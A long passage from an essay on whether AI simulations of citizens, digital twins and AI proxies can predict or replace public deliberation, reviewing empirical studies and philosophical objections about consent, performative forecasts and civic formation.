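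Some of the most encouraging results come from digital twins of 1,052 Americans, based on two-hour interviews that an AI system conducted. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that these twins scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, while models given only demographic details scored 0.74. The twins scored 0.66 on economic games. The scores are adjusted for how consistently people repeat their own answers. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers and their twins match 66%, the twins score about 0.83.

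Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test. They took people who had already answered more than 500 questions, put each person's answers into a twin's prompt, and gave people and twins the same 19 new studies. They measured accuracy by the distance between the two answers as a share of the scale, so a twin that answers 6 out of 7 when the person answers 5 scores 0.83. They also measured whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did so too, which is the correlation in this table:

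| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers made the twins no more accurate than the demographic facts alone, within the margin of error. The answers did improve the correlation, but it remained low.

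A model can have this weakness and still score high accuracy. Suppose half the town's residents rate relocation 3 out of 7 and the other half rate it 5. A model that answers 4 for everyone has an accuracy of 0.83, even though it doesn't distinguish between residents. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality tests, where many models had low average errors because their answers stayed close to what is typical of people in general.

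The twins' average answers were also off, by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues note that this is roughly the error to expect from a sample of ten people. A council that wanted the town's average view could do about as well by phoning ten residents at random.

Newer methods do somewhat better. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a system that identifies what each new question depends on, then searches the person's earlier answers for relevant evidence. With one small model, this raised the share of exact matches from 57% to 62% on one round of answers and from 56% to 63% on another. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) also suggests that both the organisation and the length of the record matter.

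### Predicting choices between policies

Supporters of "augmented democracy" want software agents to help citizens choose among many separate policies instead of accepting a whole party programme. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested the idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in the two main candidates' programmes. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then had the models predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political leaning.

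The best model predicted 77% of the choices correctly, and several others about 70%. These models usually beat a simple rule that left-wing volunteers always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. That rule is a fairly weak baseline, because a model could beat it just by learning which proposals were popular with everyone. The models also had no data on the earlier choices of the people they were predicting, so they were closer to persona agents than to the twins in Peng's study.

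The models were more useful for estimating the whole group's opinion. The views of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were among all 267. Adding a model's predictions for some of the others raised this to about 75%. With a quarter of the volunteers, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. So a model may add a lot to a very small survey but much less to a larger one. All six models also predicted the views of liberals better than those of conservatives, and the views of graduates better than those of non-graduates.

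### Sending an AI representative

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where people can send an AI agent to deliberate for them. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It then joins discussions by itself, writes an opinion on the user's behalf, and may propose a statement for the group to adopt. Every agent ranks the proposed statements, and a voting rule picks the winner. The user can correct anything the agent has written.

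By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. Low and colleagues did not measure how often an agent's opinion matched its user's, but they found that opinions were more alike when agents wrote them from their notes than when agents first interviewed their users about the topic. Average similarity was 0.745 for opinions written from notes and 0.649 for those written after interviews, on a scale where 1 means the same in content. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The agents seem to have partly expressed the underlying model's usual view of the subject, though only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people interviewed may have been unusual.

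Users could have caught such mistakes, but only 8 of the 91 whose agents ran on the site ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. A weekly email showed each user something their agent had recently done, so they had at least some chance to notice mistakes.

The winning statements also tended to be vague. Two AI judges rated the site's method better than nine alternatives at representing the agents' views, but gave its statements only 1.5 and 2.2 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Low and colleagues leave open whether users' own views change when their agents do the deliberating.

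### A simulated public

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can stand in for a deliberating public. The study used 640 Korean personas, with equal numbers for every combination of sex, age group, education and region. Each persona had a written life story and chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions. The questions came from two national surveys, one on the environment and one on the low birth rate, so the researchers could compare the personas' answers with those of real Koreans.

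The main model, GPT-6-sol, missed demographic groups' opinions by an average of 29 percentage points. Nearly all its personas answered that the government should promote flexible work for parents before raising parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of the public. Only 11% of the personas chose tax breaks for families over cash payments, compared with 56% of the public. The personas missed the eight national results by an average of 31 points, while guessing an even split on every question would have missed by about 9.

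The personas also failed to reproduce differences between groups. When one group in the survey favoured a position more than another, the personas matched the direction in 49 of 110 comparisons, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in ten. Within groups, the personas were far more alike than real people. On environmental questions with eight or nine options, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same top two options 4 to 8% of the time, while two personas matched in the same way did so almost half the time.

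GPT-6-sol missed the national results by 41 points with no persona, 30 with four demographic facts, and 31 with the full life story, so detail beyond the demographic facts didn't help. The other five models missed by 23 to 31 points, and none got the direction right in most comparisons. GPT-6-sol did about as badly when it received the surveys' original questions, or when it played Americans.

Jang and colleagues then put the personas into groups of six, with three on each side of a question. In each of three rounds, every persona read the discussion so far and spoke once. Between 35% and 50% of the personas changed sides, and most groups moved from an even split to a clear majority, which looks like persuasion.

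To check, the researchers ran the same groups again but showed each agent only its own earlier remarks. In five of the six models, the average number of agents who ended on each side was nearly the same as in the original runs. Seeing the others' remarks had some effect on individual groups, mostly on the one question that had divided the personas from the start, but much of the movement happened without it. On six of seven questions, groups also ended in similar places whether they began evenly split, all on one side or all on the other.

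When one line in the first-round instructions reminded each agent which side it supported, the share of GPT-6-sol agents that changed sides fell from about half to almost none. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore make a simulated public look open-minded or stubborn.

Little of this was visible in the transcripts. Two AI judges rated the solitary agents' reasoning and respect for other views at least as highly as those of the agents that debated. They also rated groups in which no agent changed sides about as highly as the other groups, or higher.

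### The test against a real panel

South Korea held a deliberative poll in 2017 on whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. A panel of 471 citizens answered a survey, studied material from both sides, and met for three days. The organisers released the individual answers to the first survey, so Jang and colleagues could build 498 AI agents from real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both cases and debated in groups of six.

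The table shows the share who favoured finishing the reactors, among those who chose a side:

| | First survey | After reading | After discussion | After solitary remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
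| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

All six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel recommended finishing it. The closest simulation missed the final share by 10 points, whereas predicting no change from the first survey would have missed by about 2.

That comparison is a little unfair, since the agents didn't know how their human counterparts had answered the first survey. When the researchers gave them those answers, five of the six models produced a majority for finishing the reactors, mostly because agents took the side they had been given, but every model still missed by more than 5 points.

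The real panel's steady percentages leave out undecided people, who fell from 35.8% of the panel at the first survey to 3.3% by the end. Support for finishing the reactors therefore rose from about 37% to 57% of the whole panel, and support for halting them from about 28% to 39%. About a third of the panel formed a settled view, and they divided between the two options in proportions close to those of people who had already decided. When the agents could also answer "undecided", between 11% and 67% did so at first, depending on the model.

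Another experiment suggests why the agents' debates resembled solitary thinking. The researchers gave agents the same argument against their current view but changed who had supposedly made it. GPT-6-sol agents changed sides 93% of the time when the argument appeared to be their own earlier remark, 75% when it had no source, 34% when it came from an expert and 18% when it came from another participant. People in a deliberative poll are unlikely to follow this pattern, though they may trust each other too little or too much.

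The simulations were inaccurate even though all six models could correctly say what the panel had recommended when the researchers asked them directly. Giving the reactors a fictional name didn't make any model's results much more accurate.

When two groups of real respondents differed by more than 5 points in the first survey, the models did identify the more supportive group in at least 17 of 21 comparisons. This is far better than in the national surveys, perhaps because the agents were now told which party their counterparts supported.

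Jang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their simulated discussion had no moderators and no experts to question, and was much shorter than three days. The agents had only five facts about each person. The organisers never released individual answers to the later surveys, so nobody can check which people the models got wrong. The debates covered only Korean policy questions. The researchers also turned off the models' extended reasoning, and most of the six models were smaller and cheaper, so the best current systems might do better.

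The study also didn't test every way of predicting a deliberation. A forecaster trained on past polls wouldn't have to imitate 498 citizens, and could start by assuming that undecided people will divide much as the others have. Such a forecast might be much more accurate than the simulations, though it could still fail on an issue where discussion changes many minds. Even an accurate forecast would leave open whether it could replace the panel's decision.

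### Predicting the Federal Reserve

Simulations of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee look much more successful. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses five AI agents. One interprets market prices, another drafts three policy options, and three play typical committee members who study economic data, discuss the options and vote. The best version was 93.75% accurate for 2023 and 2024.

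The system was right about 15 of 16 meetings. It got the direction right every time and once missed the size of the change by a quarter of a percentage point. With so few meetings, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100%. The committee left rates unchanged nine times, so a forecaster who always predicted no change would have scored 56%. A forecaster who assumed the committee would repeat its last decision to raise, cut or hold rates would have got the direction right at 12 meetings.

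Market prices are a much harder standard to beat. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) found that the outcome traders on the prediction market Kalshi thought most likely the day before a meeting was correct for every meeting since 2022. The comparison isn't exact, because FedSight used information from two days before each meeting. Its agents also read market probabilities and the committee members' published projections of future rates, so its score doesn't show that the simulated discussion added anything to what traders already knew.

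*Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs* (Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa, 2025) used no market prices, and its results were very different from FedSight's. Seven agents with different attitudes to inflation debated 60 meetings from 2000 to 2025, chosen mostly from around changes in policy. The agents predicted 31 correctly, one more than they would have by always predicting no change. Debate helped a little, raising the score from 0.42 to 0.48 on a measure that balances missed changes against false alarms. These meetings were harder to predict than FedSight's, and the agents ran on a small 2024 model, so the lack of market prices can't explain the whole difference.

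*FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) reports the strongest results so far. Its system simulated 218 meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee from 2000 to June 2026 and correctly predicted whether the committee would raise, cut or hold rates at 91% of them. By comparison, always predicting a hold would have been correct for 65% of decisions between 2004 and 2024. Accuracy was similar for meetings after the model's training data ended, so memorization is unlikely to explain the result.

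The simulated discussion may still contribute little. In a 2025 version of the work, Kazinnik and Sinclair compared a debate among AI members with a statistical calculation in which members voted without trying to persuade each other. For the July 2025 meeting, the debate produced an interest rate of 4.42% and the calculation 4.38%. As with the Korean personas, the result was nearly the same without conversation, though here both methods came close to the real decision.

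The Fed is understandably easier to predict than a citizens' panel. Holm Hadulla (2026) explains in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico* that the simulation uses members' biographies and speeches, economic data, reports from the regional banks and the committee's own statements. Few citizens have left a comparable record of their views on nuclear power. The committee also faces much the same question eight times a year, usually chooses among a few small changes, and has goals set by Congress. Its members often signal their intentions in advance to avoid surprising markets. A citizens' panel usually meets once, on a question many of its members have never thought about.

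A town council falls somewhere in between. An AI system might predict its vote on next year's road budget from old minutes and speeches. Those records would help much less with predicting its vote on a plan to relocate sixty households if the council had never considered such a plan before.

### What simulated discussions are good for

A simulated discussion can be useful even if it wrongly predicts what people would conclude. In Jang's debates, GPT-6-sol agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons when they first spoke and 4.1 by the end, and about three quarters of them gave reasons for both sides. A council could run such a debate before a public meeting to check whether its briefing papers answer the main objections. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) also describes simulated deliberation as a cheap way to explore arguments before involving real people.

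Jang and colleagues think this is a more promising use than predicting opinion, but they had no data on the arguments real Koreans make, so they couldn't test how many the agents missed. In a simulated flood meeting, agents would probably raise cost, disruption and safety, but they would not mention the blocked culvert under the mill road unless someone had already told the council about it.

Trainee moderators could also practise on simulated groups. They could step in when one speaker dominates, see how the others respond, and rerun the discussion with a different approach. The group would need to behave realistically, but it wouldn't have to reach the conclusion that real people would. Trainees would still need practice with people, because agents that politely take turns would prepare them poorly for people who interrupt each other.

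Screening proposals is riskier because it affects what people get to decide. Suppose residents submit 67 ideas for the flood plain and a meeting has time for ten. A model combined with a small survey could estimate which ideas have the most support, much as in the Brazilian experiment. But if it predicts graduates' views more accurately than other residents', it will more often drop ideas that people without degrees would have liked. The council could publish the full list and let residents restore a rejected idea to the agenda by collecting enough signatures.

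## Would an accurate prediction of what people would decide be as good as their decision?

Suppose AI systems improve on the simulations of South Korea's nuclear panel until one can predict the result of any deliberation without error. The flood town's council asks it what residents would choose after a weekend of deliberation with the engineers, the insurers and each other, and it predicts that 54% would choose relocation. Holding the weekend would cost money and take up several hundred people's time, and the council already knows what the result would be.

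### The case for acting on the prediction

Representatives often misjudge what their constituents want, and asking the public directly is expensive. *AI preference prediction and policy making* (Lim and Savulescu, 2026) discusses how predictions of public preferences could help, and distinguishes between using them as evidence and as a procedure. A council uses a prediction as evidence if it reconsiders a plan after learning that most residents would resent it. It uses the prediction as a procedure if the predicted majority settles the matter, as a vote would.

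Using predictions as evidence is fairly easy to defend. Lim and Savulescu suggest that policymakers could use them to screen proposals for likely objections and to check their own beliefs about what the public will accept. They also separate predictions of preferences from inferences about values, a distinction also found in thick models of value.

Others would go further and let predictions decide. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that votes on each bill according to its owner's views, which the owner could override at any time. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), a book excerpt, points out that representatives already have to guess what people want on hundreds of questions from one vote every few years. An agent that knew its owner's views, and asked when it was unsure, could guess better. This looks like an improvement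 when compared with ordinary elections rather than an ideal assembly.

The most persuasive example comes from medicine, when a patient is unconscious and someone else has to choose her treatment. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would use population data to infer what she would have chosen. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reviews the case for tailoring such predictions to the individual. The patient can't decide for herself, so a more accurate prediction brings her care closer to what she would want.

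The most ambitious version comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. In his example, one of two boxes contains a diamond. Someone who wants the diamond and wrongly believes it is in box A will choose box A, but in another sense she wants box B. An AI that knew where the diamond was would serve her better by giving her box B.

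### Consent that nobody gave

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised the best-known objection to this kind of reasoning in *The Original Position* (1973). He was responding to John Rawls, who had argued that principles of justice are those people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. In Dworkin's example, a man doesn't know on Monday what his painting is worth and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable, and on Wednesday a buyer can't demand it for $100 because the man would have agreed on Monday. Dworkin concluded that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

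Yudkowsky's proposal avoids this example, since it relies on what people would want if they were well informed. Suppose instead that the buyer predicts with perfect accuracy that the owner would accept $50,000 if he knew everything relevant. The buyer takes the painting while the owner is out and leaves the money on the table. The owner has received exactly the deal he would have made, but most people would still say the buyer had no right to take the painting. The buyer treated the owner's power to refuse the sale as his own.

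The medical case shows that this objection applies only when people can't be asked. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because she would want the operation, but would have to ask her if she were awake, however certain the answer. By the same reasoning, a council could rely on predictions during tonight's flood, when there is no time to consult anyone, or for people who are not yet born. But it has months to ask residents about relocation, so it would have to ask them.

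In a vote, the people with the right to decide use that right, whereas a prediction only estimates how they would have used it. This difference remains even though people who are outvoted haven't consented to the plan. A defender of prediction can argue from their lack of consent that politics is not like selling a painting, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks a vote gives each person's consent.

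Residents could also use that right to authorise the system. They might vote to let it settle minor planning questions for two years, while keeping the power to cancel the arrangement. They would then have given actual consent to the procedure, much as they do when they elect a council. Dworkin's objection has little force here, but it would apply if the council skipped the vote because the system predicted that residents would approve.

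### Which residents, under which conditions?

A perfect system can predict what people would choose only after someone specifies the circumstances. Suppose that it gives these answers about relocation:

| What residents do before choosing | Share choosing relocation |
|---|---|
| Read the engineers' report at home | 44% |
| Discuss the plans for a weekend in mixed groups | 54% |
| Visit families who moved from another flood plain, then hold the same weekend | 61% |
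| Discuss the plans only with people on their own street | 47% |

All four predictions could be correct because they describe different events. None of those events will happen if the council acts on a prediction instead. Greater accuracy can't show which of them represents what the town wants.

Yudkowsky anticipated part of this problem. He wanted the AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and to be cautious where the extrapolation is uncertain or leads to conclusions that people today would find alien. That is sensible, but it leaves the town without a decision when different plausible conditions produce different majorities, and the river will keep rising while the system does nothing. He also wanted people's own wishes to determine how the AI extrapolates. But today's residents might choose one set of conditions and better-informed residents another, so someone would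 still have to decide whose choice counts.

The outcome of real deliberation also depends on its circumstances, as the contrast between Boulder and Dallas suggests. But a real meeting happens once, under conditions that people can see and object to beforehand. A council with a perfect simulator could try forty sets of conditions in an afternoon and publish the result it liked. The council could prevent this by publicly fixing the conditions before anyone ran the simulator, although residents would then need to argue about what makes a hearing fair.

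Someone also has to choose how to combine the predicted views. Revel and Pénigaud give an example with seven voters that can be applied to the flood plans. Four residents rank the wall first, stilts second and relocation last. Two rank stilts first, relocation second and the wall last. One ranks relocation first, stilts second and the wall last. If only first choices count, the wall wins with four votes. If each plan gets two points for a first place and one for a second, stilts win with 9 points to the wall's 8. Elections have the same difficulty, but a town usually adopts its voting rule before anyone knows which plan it will favour.

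### Can a council use a forecast of its own decision?

Besides predicting what residents would decide, the council might ask for a prediction of its own decision and learn that there is an 80% chance it will vote for relocation. Philosophers disagree about whether such a prediction is useful to people who are still making up their minds.

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argue that people cannot predict their own choice while they are deliberating about it. Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* distinguishes a weak version of this view from a strong one. On the weak version, people who are choosing can't be certain which option they will take. On the strong version, they assign no probabilities to their options. Spohn's main reason is that people choose the option they like most, however likely they were to choose it, so the probability doesn't affect their choice.

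Levi's argument uses bets. Suppose that a councillor prefers relocation, and someone offers her a bet that pays $100 if she votes for it.

- She controls her vote, so she can take the bet and then vote for relocation. She loses nothing by doing this at any price up to $100.
- If the price she will pay measures how strongly she believes something, she is certain that she will vote for relocation.
- If she is certain that she won't vote for the wall, the wall is no longer a live option for her.
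- The only live options are therefore the ones she already thinks best, and principles of rational choice have nothing left to rule out.

Levi concludes that people should not assign probabilities to their options while they deliberate. Rabinowicz takes him to mean that such probabilities would be incoherent, but Levi (2007) denies this in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. He accepts that people could have these probabilities but thinks they would be useless for deciding.

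Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects inferring what people believe from how they would bet. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he would probably lie awake worrying. A bet that affects the event can't measure what someone believed beforehand. Hájek also observes that people have plenty of evidence about their own choices. Someone torn between two job offers becomes more likely to accept one of them when the dean adds $10,000 to the salary, even if she is still undecided. Rabinowicz adds that people can use such probabilities to spend less time examining options they are unlikely to choose.

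Hájek and Rabinowicz argue, more convincingly than Spohn, that people can sensibly predict their own choices. But a narrower version of Spohn's point still holds. Even if the councillor has an 80% chance of voting for relocation, that is not a reason to vote for it.

Hájek finds the strong version especially implausible for groups, and a councillor can estimate how her four colleagues will vote. But if the system predicts that they will split evenly, its 80% forecast for the council is a forecast of her own vote, and she still has to decide which plan is better.

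Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, explains what goes wrong if a person defers to a prediction of her own decision. One person has a 30% chance of running a marathon because she keeps only 30% of her exercise resolutions. Another has a 30% chance because she must win her place by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the first runner would be wrong to treat her own willpower as a lottery draw. Vavova thinks the odds should still matter to her, since they give her a reason to find a training partner. Likewise, a council that learns it will probably postpone its decision again can set itself a deadline, and the forecast will have been very useful even though it turns out wrong.

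*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that a free agent's choices can't always be predicted, even if the agent never chooses at random and the predictor has full information about them. A councillor who always votes against the announced forecast would make it wrong every time. Councillors who always vote as the system predicts are more worrying for institutions, because they would choose whichever plan it forecast, relocation or the wall. The system's predictions would always be correct, even though nobody had judged the plans.

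### When the announcement changes the vote

Economists have long recognized that forecasts can change what they predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this concern to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because people would react to any authoritative forecast. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed for prices, and Herbert Simon for elections, that an announced forecast can still come true even when people react to it. Simon considered both voters who shift to the likely winner and voters who shift to the underdog.

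Their argument needs only a little mathematics. Let p be the announced share of support for a plan and R(p) the actual share after the announcement. The forecast is accurate if:

> R(p) = p

Actual support can't be below 0% or above 100%. So if the forecaster announces 0%, actual support is at least as high as the forecast, and if the forecaster announces 100%, it is at most as high. If R changes smoothly with p, some forecast from 0% to 100% must exactly match the support it produces.

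There may be more than one. Suppose the council announces that a share p of residents will support relocation. Each resident imagines how three neighbours will vote, taking p as the chance that each supports it, and then sides with the majority of the three. The chance that at least two of them support relocation is:

> R(p) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

Setting this equal to p gives three solutions: 0, one half and 1. If the forecaster announces that nobody will support relocation, nobody does, and if the forecaster announces that everyone will, everyone does. Both forecasts are perfectly accurate, so the forecaster can't use accuracy to choose between them, and that choice determines what the town does.

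A forecast of an even split is also accurate, but correcting a forecast on either side of it moves support further away. If the forecaster first announces 40%, support falls to about 35%. Correcting the forecast to 35% lowers support to 28%, and further corrections move it towards zero. In the same way, a first announcement of 60% leads towards unanimous support.

Scoring the forecaster can make matters worse. Suppose it gives every resident the same probability p and receives a Brier score for each vote. Announcing one half scores 0.25, while announcing 0 or 1 gives a perfect score of zero. The forecaster therefore does best by pushing the town into unanimity, whichever plan wins. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this "steering", as opposed to learning what people are like. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster who may randomise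 can always find forecasts that match outcomes on average, even when people's reactions change abruptly. But these forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the largest possible error, as the forecast of one half does here.

The example exaggerates how far people follow each other. Suppose instead that 55% of residents would support relocation without a forecast, and that half the town keeps its own view while the other half follows the three imagined neighbours. The only accurate forecast is then about 60% support. Announcing it raises support by about five points but doesn't change the outcome. In this model, more than two-thirds of residents would have to follow the forecast before several different forecasts could be accurate. So many followers are unlikely on a familiar question, but it might happen when few people have a settled view.

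Forecasts can also weaken the side they favour. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models an election in which a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory seems certain. If the candidate would otherwise have a 90% chance of winning, announcing 90% reduces the chance to about 64% in this model. Announcing 78% would be accurate, because the chance would then match the forecast.

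Better scoring rules solve only part of the problem. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that for yes-or-no questions, if a forecast has limited influence on the outcome, a suitable rule can make the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as we like. No rule can guarantee this for more than two outcomes, as there would be if the town also considered stilts.

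Sometimes there is no accurate forecast to reward. In an example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), a government imposes social distancing only if the forecast chance of many Covid cases is above one half, and distancing always prevents them. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few cases, while a lower one leads to many. The forecaster can instead announce that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it, which remains true whatever the government does. The town can use this method for the river by asking about flooding with and without the wall. It can't use it for the vote, because the council would learn nothing from a forecast of the decision that takes the decision as given.

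Keeping the forecast secret would stop it from influencing residents, but they could not challenge a decision based on it. Influence also isn't always harmful. *The democratic ethics of artificially intelligent polling* defends highly predictive election polls against the objections that they undermine independent judgement and encourage tactical voting. A resident who learns that her favourite plan has no chance may reasonably support a compromise. But she would be worse off if the forecaster had picked the winner by choosing which accurate forecast to announce.

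### What perfect accuracy would leave unanswered

Lavi asks what would still be wrong with the agents if engineers fixed their errors, bias and other technical faults. One worry is that if people are misled, a perfect agent would faithfully vote for their mistaken view. That is a serious problem, and so is the possibility that most people want something unjust, but ordinary elections have both problems. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* argues that widespread preferences should not prevail where different ethical theories firmly agree against them. That would apply whether officials learned the preferences from a model or a vote.

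Other objections are partly doubts about accuracy. Revel and Pénigaud argue that everyone can understand how "one person, one vote" treats people equally, but nobody can easily check how a language model has weighed their words. If residents knew the system was perfect, they would have less reason to inspect it. In practice, the council would have to keep holding some real deliberations to check it, perhaps on one in ten questions, chosen at random. But those deliberations wouldn't show that the system was right about conditions nobody had tried.

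Revel and Pénigaud's concern about criticism would become more serious as the predictions improved. Elected politicians can claim to represent the people, but everyone knows that the claim can be disputed. A government with a trusted model of the public's will could tell its opponents that they were resisting what they themselves would want. A council might tell a resident who objected to relocation that she would agree if she thought about it longer. If the prediction is right, the council can give her the reasons that would persuade her and let her consider them. But she cannot find out whether it is right if the council uses it to end the conversation.

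An AI system also can't take responsibility for the decision. Revel and Pénigaud point out that officials can answer for the principles they apply, while a language model can produce a plausible justification for almost any result. A council could accept responsibility for acting on the model's prediction, but then the council would be making the decision, using the prediction as evidence. Lazar and Manuali, in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, similarly argue against using language models to make formal democratic decisions and favour using them to strengthen the public discussion around those decisions.

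The objection about consent depends least on how well the system works. Voting is an act, and it can commit people to a plan in a way that a correct prediction about them can't. If the town raises taxes to pay for relocation, a resident who voted for the plan has helped to bring about that cost, while a resident whom the system correctly counted as a supporter was never asked and has made no commitment.

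## What happens to people's own judgement when AI advises them?

Residents whom nobody consults also get no practice in making decisions. Some political thinkers consider this the more serious loss, because they value participation partly for its effect on the people who take part. If they are right, a council that acted on perfect predictions could make good decisions for twenty years and still leave the town with residents who no longer knew how to run it.

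John Stuart Mill thought that even occasional public duties improved people, because they required a citizen to "weigh interests not his own". Alexis de Tocqueville, who studied American democracy in the 1830s, made a similar case for the jury. He accepted that juries were slower than judges and more likely to make legal mistakes, but he thought jury service spread habits of mind that were "the soundest preparation for free institutions".

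*Politics Cannot be Simulated*, a 2026 essay from the Cosmos Institute, an academy for technologists, distinguishes aggregation, which turns people's preferences into decisions, from formation, which makes people better at governing themselves. Most projects that use AI in democracy help with aggregation, for example by summarising opinions or drafting statements that many people will accept. The essay argues that no AI system can supply formation, because people develop judgement by sharing responsibility for a decision with others who will also live with the result. AI can at most make formation easier to begin, for example by putting a planning document into plain language.

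Ancient Athens, the essay's main example, supports only part of this, because constant practice may have made its citizens confident and engaged without making them wise. They could attend about forty meetings of the Assembly a year, and most served a year on the council that set its agenda. But the Assembly also voted to execute its own generals after the battle of Arginusae.

The philosopher Jon Elster raised a different difficulty in *The Market and the Forum* (1986). He argued that political education can only be a by-product of trying to decide something well. Jurors learn from a trial because they are trying to reach the right verdict. If the flood town held hearings only to improve its residents while a machine made the decisions, people would soon stop taking the hearings seriously. The formative argument therefore works only if people have real decisions to make and make them tolerably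 well, since their mistakes harm others and educating jurors would not justify imprisoning someone wrongly.

### Jury service and voting

Judgement is hard to measure, so researchers have mostly tested whether one public duty makes people more likely to take up another. In *Jury Service and Electoral Participation*, Gastil, Deess and colleagues (2008) matched court records to voting records in eight American counties and found voting histories for 65% of 13,237 people who had sat in a jury box. They compared jurors who had deliberated with jurors whose trials ended early, for example because the two sides settled. This comparison is reasonable because jurors seldom influence whether a trial ends early.

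The effect appeared only among people who had voted in fewer than half of previous elections and then served on a criminal jury. If their jury reached a verdict, their later turnout was 4.3 percentage points higher than that of similar jurors whose trials ended early. If the jury deadlocked on at least one charge, it was 6.8 points higher.

The study's evidence that deliberation caused the increase in turnout is suggestive at best. The result for verdicts was significant only at the 10% level. Turnout among alternates, who hear the trial but don't deliberate, rose 2.2 points, which could easily be chance, and so could the gap between them and the jurors who reached verdicts. The finding that turnout rose more when juries had more charges to consider is better evidence. Deadlocked juries also talked for nine hours on average, compared with under four for juries that reached a verdict.

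Hans, Gastil and Feller (2014), in *Deliberative Democracy and the American Civil Jury*, re-examined the civil trials and found that jurors voted more afterwards if their jury had twelve members or had to be unanimous. A plausible reason, based on earlier experiments with mock juries, is that juries that need unanimity discuss the facts more thoroughly and draw out members with minority views. But the researchers examined these subgroups after finding no overall effect, which makes a chance result more likely.

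A Spanish study suggests that civic duty can raise turnout without any deliberation. Spain chooses its polling station officers by lottery, and they have to serve. Artes and Jurado (2023), in *Compulsory civic duty and turnout*, surveyed 279 people who served in April 2019 and 1,319 who were not drafted. The officers were about 8% more likely to report voting in the May elections, but the difference had vanished by November, and their attitudes to democracy did not change at any point. Officers spend a day checking identity cards and do not deliberate as jurors do, so some of the jury effect may come simply from having done one's duty. The jury effect does seem to last longer, since the typical juror's record covered about five years after the trial.

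### What assemblies leave behind

Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether taking part in a citizens' assembly makes people more active in civic life. In *The Good Council*, Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) followed an Austrian assembly that met for six weekends in 2024 to discuss wealth inequality and decide how to give away €25 million of an heiress's money. A selection algorithm with a random element chose the 50 members from a pool of volunteers, so the researchers could compare members with volunteers who were not chosen. Members learned a lot about the distribution of wealth, but the researchers found no measurable effect on their confidence in their own political abilities or on their civic engagement. With only 50 members, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

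German assemblies had the opposite result. *The Impact of Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Resilience* compares 435 people who met their members of parliament in six districts with 2,748 others from the same districts. Taking part substantially increased political trust, participation and people's sense that they could influence politics. Two days in an assembly run by Lisbon's city government also made people more likely to think politicians would listen, according to *The Effects of Participating in Government-Led Citizens' Assemblies*.

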